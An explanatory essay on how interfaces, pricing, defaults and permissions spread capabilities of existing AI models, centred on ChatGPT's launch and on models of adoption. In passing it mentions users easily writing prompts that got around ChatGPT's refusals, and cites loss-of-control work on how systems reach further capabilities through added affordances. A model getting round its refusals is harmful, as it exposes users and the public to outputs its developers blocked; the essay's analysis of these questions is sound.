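# How new interfaces and packaging spread AI capabilities that already existed

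## What can change when the model does not

An AI model is a trained network. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, but the way people reach the model can still change. A company can put it behind a chat box, cut the price, add it to a messaging app or let it read a user's email. Each of these is a packaging change, meaning a change in how a model is offered that leaves its weights the same. Packaging changes have at times brought a capability to millions of people who had paid it little attention, and misuse and public alarm have sometimes followed.

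The website This Person Does Not Exist is a small, early case. In December 2018 researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia presented StyleGAN, a model that generates lifelike portraits of people who have never lived, and they later released a trained version. On 11 February 2019 Phillip Wang, a software engineer, posted a web page that only showed one such face and replaced it with another when refreshed. Wang wrote that he had put up "that specific pretrained model" to make the public aware of the technology, according to PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019). He had counted more than 4 million visits by the time imitators appeared later that month, according to the magazine Inverse's *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats*. Nvidia's faces had already made news in December, but most people had no way to produce one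 themselves until Wang's site appeared.

### From the weights to the user

Five layers can lie between a model and the person who uses it.

- The weights are the innermost layer. Anyone who has the file, suitable hardware and some technical skill can run the model.
- An API is a programming interface through which developers send requests to the model from their own software, while another company runs the hardware.
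- A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and it can raise performance considerably.
- The interface is what the user sees and does: a text box, a button, a voice call.
- Distribution covers the routes by which the product reaches people, such as a shared link, an app store or a place inside an app they already have.

Not every product has all five. Wang's page had almost no scaffold. It was a simple wrapper, a product that mainly adds an interface to someone else's model.

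The layers differ greatly in how much money, skill and infrastructure they require of the user. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) groups these requirements under access, which it separates from release, the act of making a component available. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta lets people download. Running it on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even at reduced numerical precision, and these cost about $200,000 before servers. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $16 per million of output, by the paper's early 2025 figures. A chat interface is commonly free for limited use. *Beyond Release* also notes that lower barriers help people with bad intentions and few computer skills.

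An interface can hide the layers beneath it, including content filters, and a provider can swap the underlying model without notice. Users who see only the chat box often cannot tell which layer has changed, so they may be wrong to assume that the model stayed the same.

### Six kinds of packaging change

AI companies routinely change how they package their models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 consist largely of such changes. The examples below come from six entries in those notes, none of which announces a new model.

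| Kind of change | What it alters | Example from ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of interaction | How people make a request and receive the result | Study notes become flashcards that the user taps to flip (22 September) |
| Price and sign-up | What people must pay or do before they can start | Finances, a feature that works with a user's linked financial accounts, opens to free users in the US (2 October) |
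| Placement inside a familiar service | Where people meet the model | Some US subscribers can text their "dot", a personal agent, through iMessage (28 October) |
| Defaults and presets | What happens when the user chooses nothing | The coding tool Codex suggests the user's next message unless the user turns this off (9 October) |
| Tools and permissions | What the system can read or do | Users can connect their iCloud mail and calendar (27 October) |
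| Visibility of outputs | Who else sees the results | Users can make public a profile showing websites they built with ChatGPT (29 September) |

These kinds of change overlap. Texting a dot, for example, moves the agent into an app people already use and replaces one form of interaction with another. The distinctions are still useful because the changes affect different people. A lower price matters to people who would not pay, and a default matters to people who never open the settings menu. Public outputs reach people who have not used the product at all. New permissions are somewhat different because they expand what the system can do in the world as well as who can conveniently use it.

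### What the model can do, and what people get from it

The statement that a capability "already existed" can refer to what the model can do, what a given user can get it to do, or how many people actually do so. A model may be able to write working software even though a shop owner has no practical way to get software out of it and only a few thousand programmers try. A packaging change can greatly change what users can get the model to do and how many of them do it, without changing what the model can do.

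A vocabulary for the first two comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Its central term is affordances: the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available. Internet access is one. The paper then defines three sets of capabilities:

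- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

In the paper's examples, a trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but neither of the other two. A system such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, which puts such sums outside its contextual capabilities. The sums become reachable if it can browse the web and find a calculator. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) later uses the idea in the same way, describing a system that is able to communicate by email but can't use that ability until someone gives it access to an email service.

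Sharkey and colleagues include interfaces, plugins, scaffolding programs, guardrails and the extent of distribution in what determines a system's affordances. On their account, then, most packaging changes expand what a system can do in context without changing its absolute capabilities.

Absolute capabilities stay constant partly by definition. If they include everything a system could do with *any* affordances, no new affordance can add to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a stricter philosophical account, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Suppose a model completes a task once in fifty attempts, and a scaffold that checks and repeats its work raises that to nine in ten. The model already had the potential to do the task, but the scaffold added the reliability that most users would pay for.

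Sharkey and colleagues define a system as including its standing instructions and any database it consults, as well as the weights. If a developer pastes the manual for a hacking tool into the system prompt, the instructions that precede every user's request, the system may acquire skills the bare model lacked. They treat this as a change in absolute capabilities even though the weights stay constant. Similarly, they class a scaffold's program as a source of affordances and the prompts inside it as shaping capabilities. A packaging change, meaning one that leaves the weights unchanged, can therefore still be a capability change by their definition, so knowing that a product uses the same model does not establish whether it can do anything new.

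The framework also does not fully answer the question about the individual user. Two people with the same chat box give the system the same affordances, but one of them may get far more out of it. The difference comes from friction, which is the time, money, skill and attention a person must spend before a tool does what they want. Diffusion is how many people use a capability and how much they use it. Sharkey and colleagues count distribution as part of affordances because they want to know how much harm a system could do. For studying adoption, it is better to separate distribution from affordances, because a model does not become more able for each user when ten million others join.

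### Capability overhang

Capability overhang is the gap between what available models can do and what people use them for. Nat Friedman, an investor who had previously run the code-hosting company GitHub, used the phrase in an October 2022 interview, which Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company* quoted the following March. Friedman had left GitHub expecting a wave of people to build products on the new models, "and then there kind of wasn't". Researchers had raced ahead, he said, leaving a "capability overhang that's just hanging out over the world". He thought this was partly because start-ups were copying OpenAI, which was then halfway between a company and a research lab. As a result, he said, they sought prestige through publications and citations rather than customers.

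Friedman was not a neutral observer. Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* recounts that he and his fellow investor Gross had put out a public call for AI products that summer. But he made the remark before ChatGPT launched, so it was not hindsight.

By 2026 companies were using the phrase "capability overhang", and its meaning had loosened. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. These are three different quantities, and the third could fall to zero if everyone used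 AI equally badly.

OpenAI's measurements come closest to that last sense. OpenAI found that, among people on the same paid plan, its models spent seven times as many tokens on reasoning for the user at the 95th percentile as for the median user. The ratio per message was almost three, so part of the gap exists because heavy users send more messages. OpenAI concedes that comparing users is an imperfect proxy, because it does not measure the most the tools can do. It also found that 19% of active users on its Enterprise plan had never tried data analysis and 12% had never used search, so putting a capability into a product does not guarantee that people will use it.

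The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting unclear product-market fit, meaning that many people may not have much need for what the product does. The objection has force because unused capability is evidence of an overhang only if people would want it once it became easy to use. A sudden rise in use after a packaging change is some of the best evidence that they would.

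### Fine-tuning for dialogue

To turn a model into a product, developers usually take one that has learned to predict text and train it further, on examples of good answers or on human ratings, until it responds helpfully in conversation. This fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is a change of model rather than packaging, even though it can look to the user like a new interface to an old model. The distinction matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model behind it for dialogue.

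Researchers disagree about how much later training changes a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper says the most natural explanation is that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. It also argues that no amount of later training can elicit what pretraining never supplied. The experiment is consistent with that stronger claim but does not prove it, because one success with few examples cannot rule out that another method would add something new.

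Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of further training, which would be odd if the ability had been there from the start. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make this dispute precise by measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. It tested two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, at several stages of training. After post-training, much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning, much like a good interface, makes an existing ability easier to reach. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, list instruction tuning among the methods that "drastically change" absolute capabilities.

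It makes sense to classify cases by whether the model's weights changed and to leave the theoretical question open. Packaging may still explain most of the success of a product launched with a newly fine-tuned model, but the launch alone doesn't prove it.

### Evidence that packaging caused the jump

A pure packaging change has to meet a simple test: the same weights, identified by version, were available before and after. Any change to the system prompt or the filters should be on record as well, for the reasons given above. Showing that the packaging *caused* a rise in use takes more:

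- a count of how many people used the capability beforehand, in the same units as the count afterwards;
- no new model, price cut or advertising campaign at the same moment, unless that is itself the change under study;
- a comparison group that did not get the change, or got it later;
- ideally a reversal, in which the company withdraws the change and use falls back.

A staged rollout can allow a comparison between people who have a new feature and people who don't yet. When Finances opened to free users in the US, free users elsewhere had to wait, and their behaviour over the same weeks would show what might have happened without it. Other launches rule out this test because they change the model and the interface at once. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat tab together with an interface that mixes text, visuals and interactive elements, so total usage figures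 could not separate the effect of the model from that of the interface.

Wang's website used Nvidia's trained model without changing its weights, but there is no good baseline for measuring how many more people it reached. Nobody seems to have counted how many people had generated a face before February 2019, and the site's 4 million visits could include repeat visits by the same people.

Alibaba's Qwen app is an unclear case of old capability spreading through new packaging. The Chinese company says the app drew more than 10 million downloads in the week after its launch on 17 November 2025 (Alibaba, 2025). Alibaba had released open Qwen3 models in April (Fortune, 2025), but the app ran on its most advanced Qwen3 model, and the flagship of that family was itself a recent release, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba's Qwen App Hits 10 Million Users in One Week*. The app was also only partly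 new, since Alibaba had renamed and refreshed its existing apps, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s main AI app debuts strongly in effort to rival ChatGPT* (2025). Some of those who downloaded it may therefore have used a predecessor. It is also hard to tell from download counts what people went on to do with the app.

A change of default at OpenAI comes closer to a full test, because the company later reversed it. In August 2025 ChatGPT gained a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. Reasoning-model use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Much of that rise came from the router selecting the reasoning model, rather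 than users doing so. The new GPT-5 models launched at the same time (Fortune, 2025), so they may also have contributed. In December OpenAI removed the router for free users, who could still select the reasoning model by hand, according to Gizmodo. One source told reporters that long waits had hurt daily use, while OpenAI said that free users preferred the standard chat. The published accounts don't give a figure for reasoning use after the removal, which would have shown how much depended on the default. The default model for free users after the switch also came from another new series, GPT-5.2.

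## ChatGPT and the models that came before it

ChatGPT is the usual, though imperfect, example of an existing AI capability that spread through a new interface. OpenAI had been selling access to large language models for more than two years when it released ChatGPT as a free chat page on 30 November 2022. A million people tried it within five days. Developers could already use close relatives of the model in ChatGPT, but not that exact model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for dialogue. OpenAI also changed the price and the form of interaction on the same day, so the launch does not show how much the chat interface alone contributed to the spread.

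### From the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family. A user sent in some text and the model continued it, so users often had to write a few examples for the model to imitate when they wanted a particular task done. OpenAI ran the service as a private beta, admitted people on request and reviewed each customer's product before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). By September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020).

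Paid plans for OpenAI's GPT-3 API began on 1 October 2020. After a free trial, customers could pay $100 a month for 2 million tokens, roughly 3,000 pages of text, or $400 a month for 10 million. Those prices would rule out most hobbyists, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap* (2020). Even so, by March 2021 OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 apps using GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

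OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021). It had also improved the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. A text box in a browser was therefore available a year before ChatGPT, although OpenAI offered it mainly for developers to build prototypes.

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. InstructGPT was GPT-3 trained further on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, illustrated the difference between the two models in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with other topics, such as the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as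 if the request were part of a list on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out through prompts. It argues that this training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. OpenAI had put an early version of InstructGPT on its API in January 2021, so developers had a model that followed plain instructions almost two years before ChatGPT.

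On 1 September 2022 OpenAI then cut the price of Davinci, its most powerful GPT-3 model, from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, according to *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (2022), a forum post signed by Angela of OpenAI. New users also received $18 of credit to spend within three months, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022). At the new price, that credit bought 900,000 Davinci tokens, or about 675,000 words.

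On Monday 28 November, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, an improved model for following instructions, at the same price of 2 cents per 1,000 tokens (xguru, 2022). It released ChatGPT two days later. Both models belonged to what OpenAI called the GPT-3.5 series, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

### How much of the model was new

The best evidence that ChatGPT spread existing capabilities comes from the people who built it. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, is based on interviews with four of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially between the models", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, another of the four, said that the same basic models had been available through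 OpenAI's API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

Both also described changes to the model. Leike said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more aligned with what people want to do with it, and Schulman said that it inferred a user's intent more readily. Their colleague Liam Fedus said that the team had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, added conversational data and adjusted the training somewhat. The conversational data had "a big positive impact", he said.

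OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT in its launch post. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and then tuned the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

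In the post, OpenAI compared how the two models responded to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined what might have surprised him. A single example chosen by the developer proves little, but it shows the kind of improvement that users would notice and standard benchmarks might not detect.

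A test of text-davinci-003 helps to reconcile Schulman's statement with Fedus's. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the data company Scale AI, compared the model with its predecessor, text-davinci-002, on classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%. With no examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older one's accuracy with examples. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result.

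The older model could already do this task if the user knew to supply examples. The new training made the examples unnecessary. This would help a newcomer typing a plain question, but a benchmark that includes examples in the prompt would not show any of the gain.

On other tasks the models differed in capability, not just convenience. Scale found that text-davinci-003 could write rhyming poems on request, which its predecessor largely failed to do. *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (2023) tested whether models could identify kinds of user request that nobody had listed in advance. ChatGPT did better than both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the original GPT-3 failed at the tasks altogether. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times since launch, so the comparison may overstate the abilities of the version first released.

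How old the capability was therefore depends on which earlier model ChatGPT is compared with. ChatGPT responded much better to plain instructions than the GPT-3 of 2020, but it differed much less from text-davinci-003, which had gone on sale two days earlier.

### OpenAI did not expect a hit

OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. ChatGPT passed 1 million users within five days, according to the Fortune article *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Altman later said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

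These people knew the model's abilities better than almost anyone, and even the most optimistic of them was wrong by a factor of ten. Knowing what a model can do was evidently a poor guide to how many people would want it. Fedus had good reason to be cautious, since he had seen many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot and thought this one was unlikely to succeed.

Accounts of the private trial conflict. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers had not taken to the chatbot as the company hoped, because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right training data. Brockman described the public release as almost a "Hail Mary". But Schulman told Heaven that testers had "positive impressions of the product", and Fedus said the private beta had given the team confidence.

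The team also debated whether to launch a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping it general. The product's working name was "Chat with GPT-3.5", according to The Verge's *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). The name suggests at least some of the team thought of it as a new way to reach an existing model.

### How many people came

The figure of 1 million users in five days came from OpenAI, which could count its own accounts. The more famous figure, 100 million users in two months, came from analysts at the bank UBS, in a research note that Reuters reported in early February 2023. They used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic from outside, and concluded that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January. They also estimated that it had about 13 million unique visitors a day.

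People inside the company gave a much lower number. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported in the same week that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day. Heaven wrote in March of "tens of millions of users", which is closer to Roose's figure.

Some of the gap may come from what each source counted. An outside firm can estimate how many browsers load a page, but it may count someone with a phone and a laptop twice, and it cannot easily tell a curious visitor from an account holder. That does not obviously explain why the estimate of daily visitors was more than double the inside figure for visits. Roth's *ChatGPT’s weekly users have doubled in less than a year* reports that OpenAI later announced 100 million weekly users, in November 2023, and had doubled that by August 2024. A weekly count is stricter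 than a monthly one, so the later announcement does not disprove the UBS estimate, but it does not confirm it either.

Even the lower figure, thirty million people, is at least 300 times the "tens of thousands" of developers who had used GPT-3 by 2021. This comparison covers only direct use. Many more people had used GPT-3 through the apps those developers built, and there seems to be no published count of them, so the growth in total use is harder to measure.

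### Several changes at once

OpenAI's launch combined changes that a careful experiment would have introduced one at a time.

| Feature | On the API before 30 November 2022 | In ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tuned to follow instructions | Tuned on conversations as well |
| Price | 2 cents per 1,000 tokens for the largest models, after $18 of free credit | Free |
| Access | Open to developers in supported countries, with no application since November 2021 | Open to the public, with no application |
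| Memory within a conversation | The user or developer had to include the earlier text | The chat software did this automatically |
| Sharing | Prompts and completions in a tool for developers | Readable exchanges that people posted as screenshots |

OpenAI stopped requiring applications a year before it released ChatGPT, which makes the effect of this change the easiest to separate from the rest. No comparable rush followed. OpenAI still projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, according to documents that Kahn saw, which suggests a fairly small business. Open sign-up may have been necessary for ChatGPT's growth, but it was not enough on its own.

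The effect of price can be partly separated from the effect of the interface. OpenAI had already cut its prices by two-thirds in September, and the free credit covered far more text than a curious person was likely to need, so a first try cost almost nothing. But the credit expired, while ChatGPT was free and unmetered, and there is no way to know how many people would have tried ChatGPT if OpenAI had charged from the first day. Altman put the computing cost to the company at "single-digit cents" per interaction.

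Both comparisons are limited because the API was for developers, and most other people had no reason to look at its terms. Free and open access might have had a larger effect on a product that OpenAI aimed at the public from the start.

ChatGPT's memory within a conversation came mostly from the software around the model. The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the chat program sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Developers could have done the same with InstructGPT, though the result would probably have been worse because OpenAI had not trained that model on conversations. Nobody appears to have published a test from the time that measured the difference. Schulman thought the back-and-forth mattered because it let people work towards what they wanted without writing a perfect request.

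The effect of ChatGPT's dialogue training cannot be separated from that of its chat page, because OpenAI released the two together. For three months, people could get the new model from OpenAI only through the chat page, and OpenAI had not given the public a similar page for an older model. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced access for developers in March 2023. The closest comparison is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT, but two days is too short to judge its reception, and ChatGPT soon drew attention away from it.

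The effect of screenshots is hard to isolate for a different reason. People shared them because the answers were good and the format was easy to read, so their effect depended on both the model and the interface. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed filled up with them in the days after the release. They may also have helped new users with a problem Brockman described, which was that private testers did not know what to ask. Anyone who arrived in December had probably seen other people's questions. This could explain the difference between the trial and the launch, but no one has tested it.

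### Who knew about the launch

OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a minor release, a "research preview" meant to collect feedback. Hao and Warzel reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had been released. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, told The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the company had not told the board in advance and that board members learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, so she was on one side of a bitter dispute when she gave this account.

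Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after that dispute, responded in The Economist the same month. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Their defence depends on the assumption that a new way of using an existing model needs less attention from a board than a new model.

The team had reasoned in much the same way before the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that they "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", since GPT-3.5 was already in use. OpenAI staff and outside groups still tried to make the model misbehave, and trusted users had early access. The testers found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 also produced all of them. Schulman said that limited evaluations had shown ChatGPT to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

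That judgement may well have been correct about the model's behaviour, but the team did not foresee how many people would use it. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made many problems they already knew about "bubble up and become critical". Her examples were bias and the ease of writing prompts that got around the model's refusals. Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and that better choices of training data might have reduced the problem.

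### ChatGPT's users in 2026

ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). At the end of July, OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users about seven months sooner.

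In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). By early December the company was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). OpenAI has replaced the underlying model many times since 2022 and added search, images, voice and agents, so these totals don't measure how much the original chat page contributed.

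## Why less effort can produce a sudden jump in use

A modest cut in the effort a tool requires can greatly increase its use, for two reasons. Most interested people will put up with only a little trouble, so nearly all of them give up if setup is long. Those who do start using the tool also attract others, which speeds up later growth. Each effect has a simple mathematical model, shown below with hypothetical numbers.

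### How much effort people tolerate

Suppose a person tries a tool if they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. Each person then has a limit on how long they would spend getting it to work. Assume these limits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so many people have little patience and a few have a lot. If the tool takes *c* minutes to get working, the share of interested people who persist is e^(−c/10).

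Suppose the share of potential users who finish setting up a tool is e^(−t/10), where t is the setup time in minutes. About 0.25% would finish an hour of setup, while about 90% would finish one minute of it. Cutting the setup from an hour to a minute would therefore bring in about 365 times as many users, even though the tool does the same thing once it is running.

In this model, every ten minutes saved multiplies the number of users by about 2.7, but the early savings add few users. Cutting the time from 60 minutes to 50 raises the share from 0.25% to 0.67%, while cutting it from 11 minutes to 1 raises the share from 33% to 90%. A company that removed one obstacle after another might see little growth in use for years and then a sudden jump, even if the last obstacle was no bigger than the others.

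This may help explain why OpenAI's decision to drop the API waitlist in November 2021 had so little visible effect. Suppose the waitlist put people off as much as 30 minutes of work would, and learning to use the API took two hours. Removing the waitlist would multiply the number of users by 20, but only from about 3 to 60 in every 10 million interested people. Almost everyone would still be unwilling to spend two hours learning to use the API.

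The factor of 365 depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The table compares the exponential case with one in which more people are very patient and the share who persist is 1/(1 + c/10).

| Effort required | Share who persist, exponential thresholds | Share who persist, more very patient people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.25% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 50% |
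| 1 minute | 90% | 91% |

In the second case, cutting the effort from an hour to a minute increases use only about sixfold. The two distributions are almost identical for easy tools but differ by a factor of more than 50 for hard ones. A company that has only offered an easy version therefore cannot tell from its own figures how many people a hard version would have lost.

The benefit matters as well as the effort. If a better model doubled the average threshold to 20 minutes, 5% of interested people would accept an hour of setup, up from 0.25%. If setup took one minute, the share would rise only from 90% to 95%. A better model could also attract people who had no interest in the old one, but the formula leaves this out because it takes the number of interested people as given.

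### Free as a special price

The model can treat price as another form of effort, but free products seem to have an appeal that it does not capture. Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely tested this in *Zero as a Special Price* (2007) by offering people a Lindt truffle for 15 cents or a Hershey's Kiss for 1 cent. More people chose the truffle. The researchers then cut both prices by a cent. The truffle still cost 14 cents more than the Kiss, but the Kiss was now free, and demand shifted towards it.

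The free chocolate still had extra appeal when the researchers repeated the experiment in a cafeteria, where customers could add the chocolate to a bill they were already paying. This suggests that the trouble of finding a coin doesn't fully explain the effect. If the same holds for software, going from a few cents to free could matter more than OpenAI's earlier price cuts. But a chocolate is a small purchase that people understand well, so the experiment only weakly supports a claim about chatbots.

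### Ease of use and usefulness

Ease of use plays a smaller role in the classic evidence on why people accept software than the threshold example might suggest. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed questionnaires to measure the two qualities and tested them in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four programs. In the first study, self-reported use had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. In the second, which asked people to predict their future use, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59.

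Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically. By that calculation, usefulness accounted for about twice as much of the variation in use as ease did in both studies. Davis also found signs that ease increases use partly because people judge a program more useful when they find it easier to operate.

A companion study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), followed people for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in their intentions to use the program. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over time.

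These results fit the threshold model better than they may seem to. Most setup effort comes at the start, so it should affect whether people begin using a program more than whether they continue. Surveys of people who already know a program also tend to miss those who gave up before getting it to work, which is when most people would drop out under the model. Still, the studies are a good reason to doubt that a convenient interface can keep people using something they don't find useful.

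### Growth through other users

The threshold model gives the number of people who would eventually try a tool, but not how quickly they do so. For that, marketing researchers often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe the spread of household goods such as refrigerators and televisions:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- *N* is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and *t* is time, here in weeks.
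- *dN/dt* is the number of new adopters per week.
- *M* is the number who will ever adopt it.
- *p* is the rate at which people adopt independently of other users, for example after reading about the product.
- *q* measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones.

The second bracket, M − N, is the number of people who have not yet adopted. The first bracket is the rate at which each of them adopts, which starts at *p* and rises as the share of adopters, N/M, grows.

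Lower friction increases *M*, because more people find the tool worth the effort. Outputs that other people can see, such as screenshots or shared pictures, raise *q*. If *p* and *q* stay the same, doubling *M* doubles the number of new adopters each week without changing the timing. Raising *q* makes the peak earlier and sharper.

New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) weeks. The table takes *p* as 0.001 per week and compares two values of *q*.

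| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Week of peak adoption | about 46 | about 12 |
| New adopters at the peak, per week | 2.6% of M | 12.6% of M |
| Total adopters after 4 weeks | 0.5% of M | 1.3% of M |
| Total adopters after 12 weeks | 2% of M | 45% of M |

After a month, both products would look minor. Two months later, nearly half of the eventual users would have adopted one of them, while the other would still be obscure. Early figures are therefore a weak guide to the final result, even for people who can see all of them.

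Bass's equation treats everyone as equally open to influence. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed another kind of threshold, which varies from person to person. It is the number or proportion of other people who must act before a given person does. He illustrates it with a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One person will riot regardless of the others, one will join after seeing a single rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

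If the crowd is the same except that someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops at one person. Granovetter lists the spread of innovations as another use of the model, and gives the example of women in Korean villages who wait to adopt birth control until enough of their neighbours have.

The result is just as sensitive to small changes in a crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, the riot stops at about six people, but if it is slightly above, nearly everyone joins. Two similar products launched to similar audiences could therefore have very different results, and the more successful one need not have been much better or easier to use.

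Granovetter's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much people copy one another. There is some evidence against such copying, since *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* found that subjective norms, meaning what people believe others think they should do, had no effect on their intentions. But seeing a friend's funny picture is different from feeling that a colleague expects you to use a word processor, and the picture also shows what the tool can do.

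### The discovery problem

A text box takes almost no effort to operate, but it doesn't show people what to type. In *The Discovery Problem*, Acevedo (2026) calls this the biggest bottleneck to AI adoption. In his example, someone fluent in AI agents could watch a marketing worker for an hour and find a dozen tasks to automate, but the marketing worker wouldn't know what to type into the same tool. Acevedo argues that templates help only if they match the person's work, and that a system that knows more about the user can make better suggestions but doesn't solve the problem.

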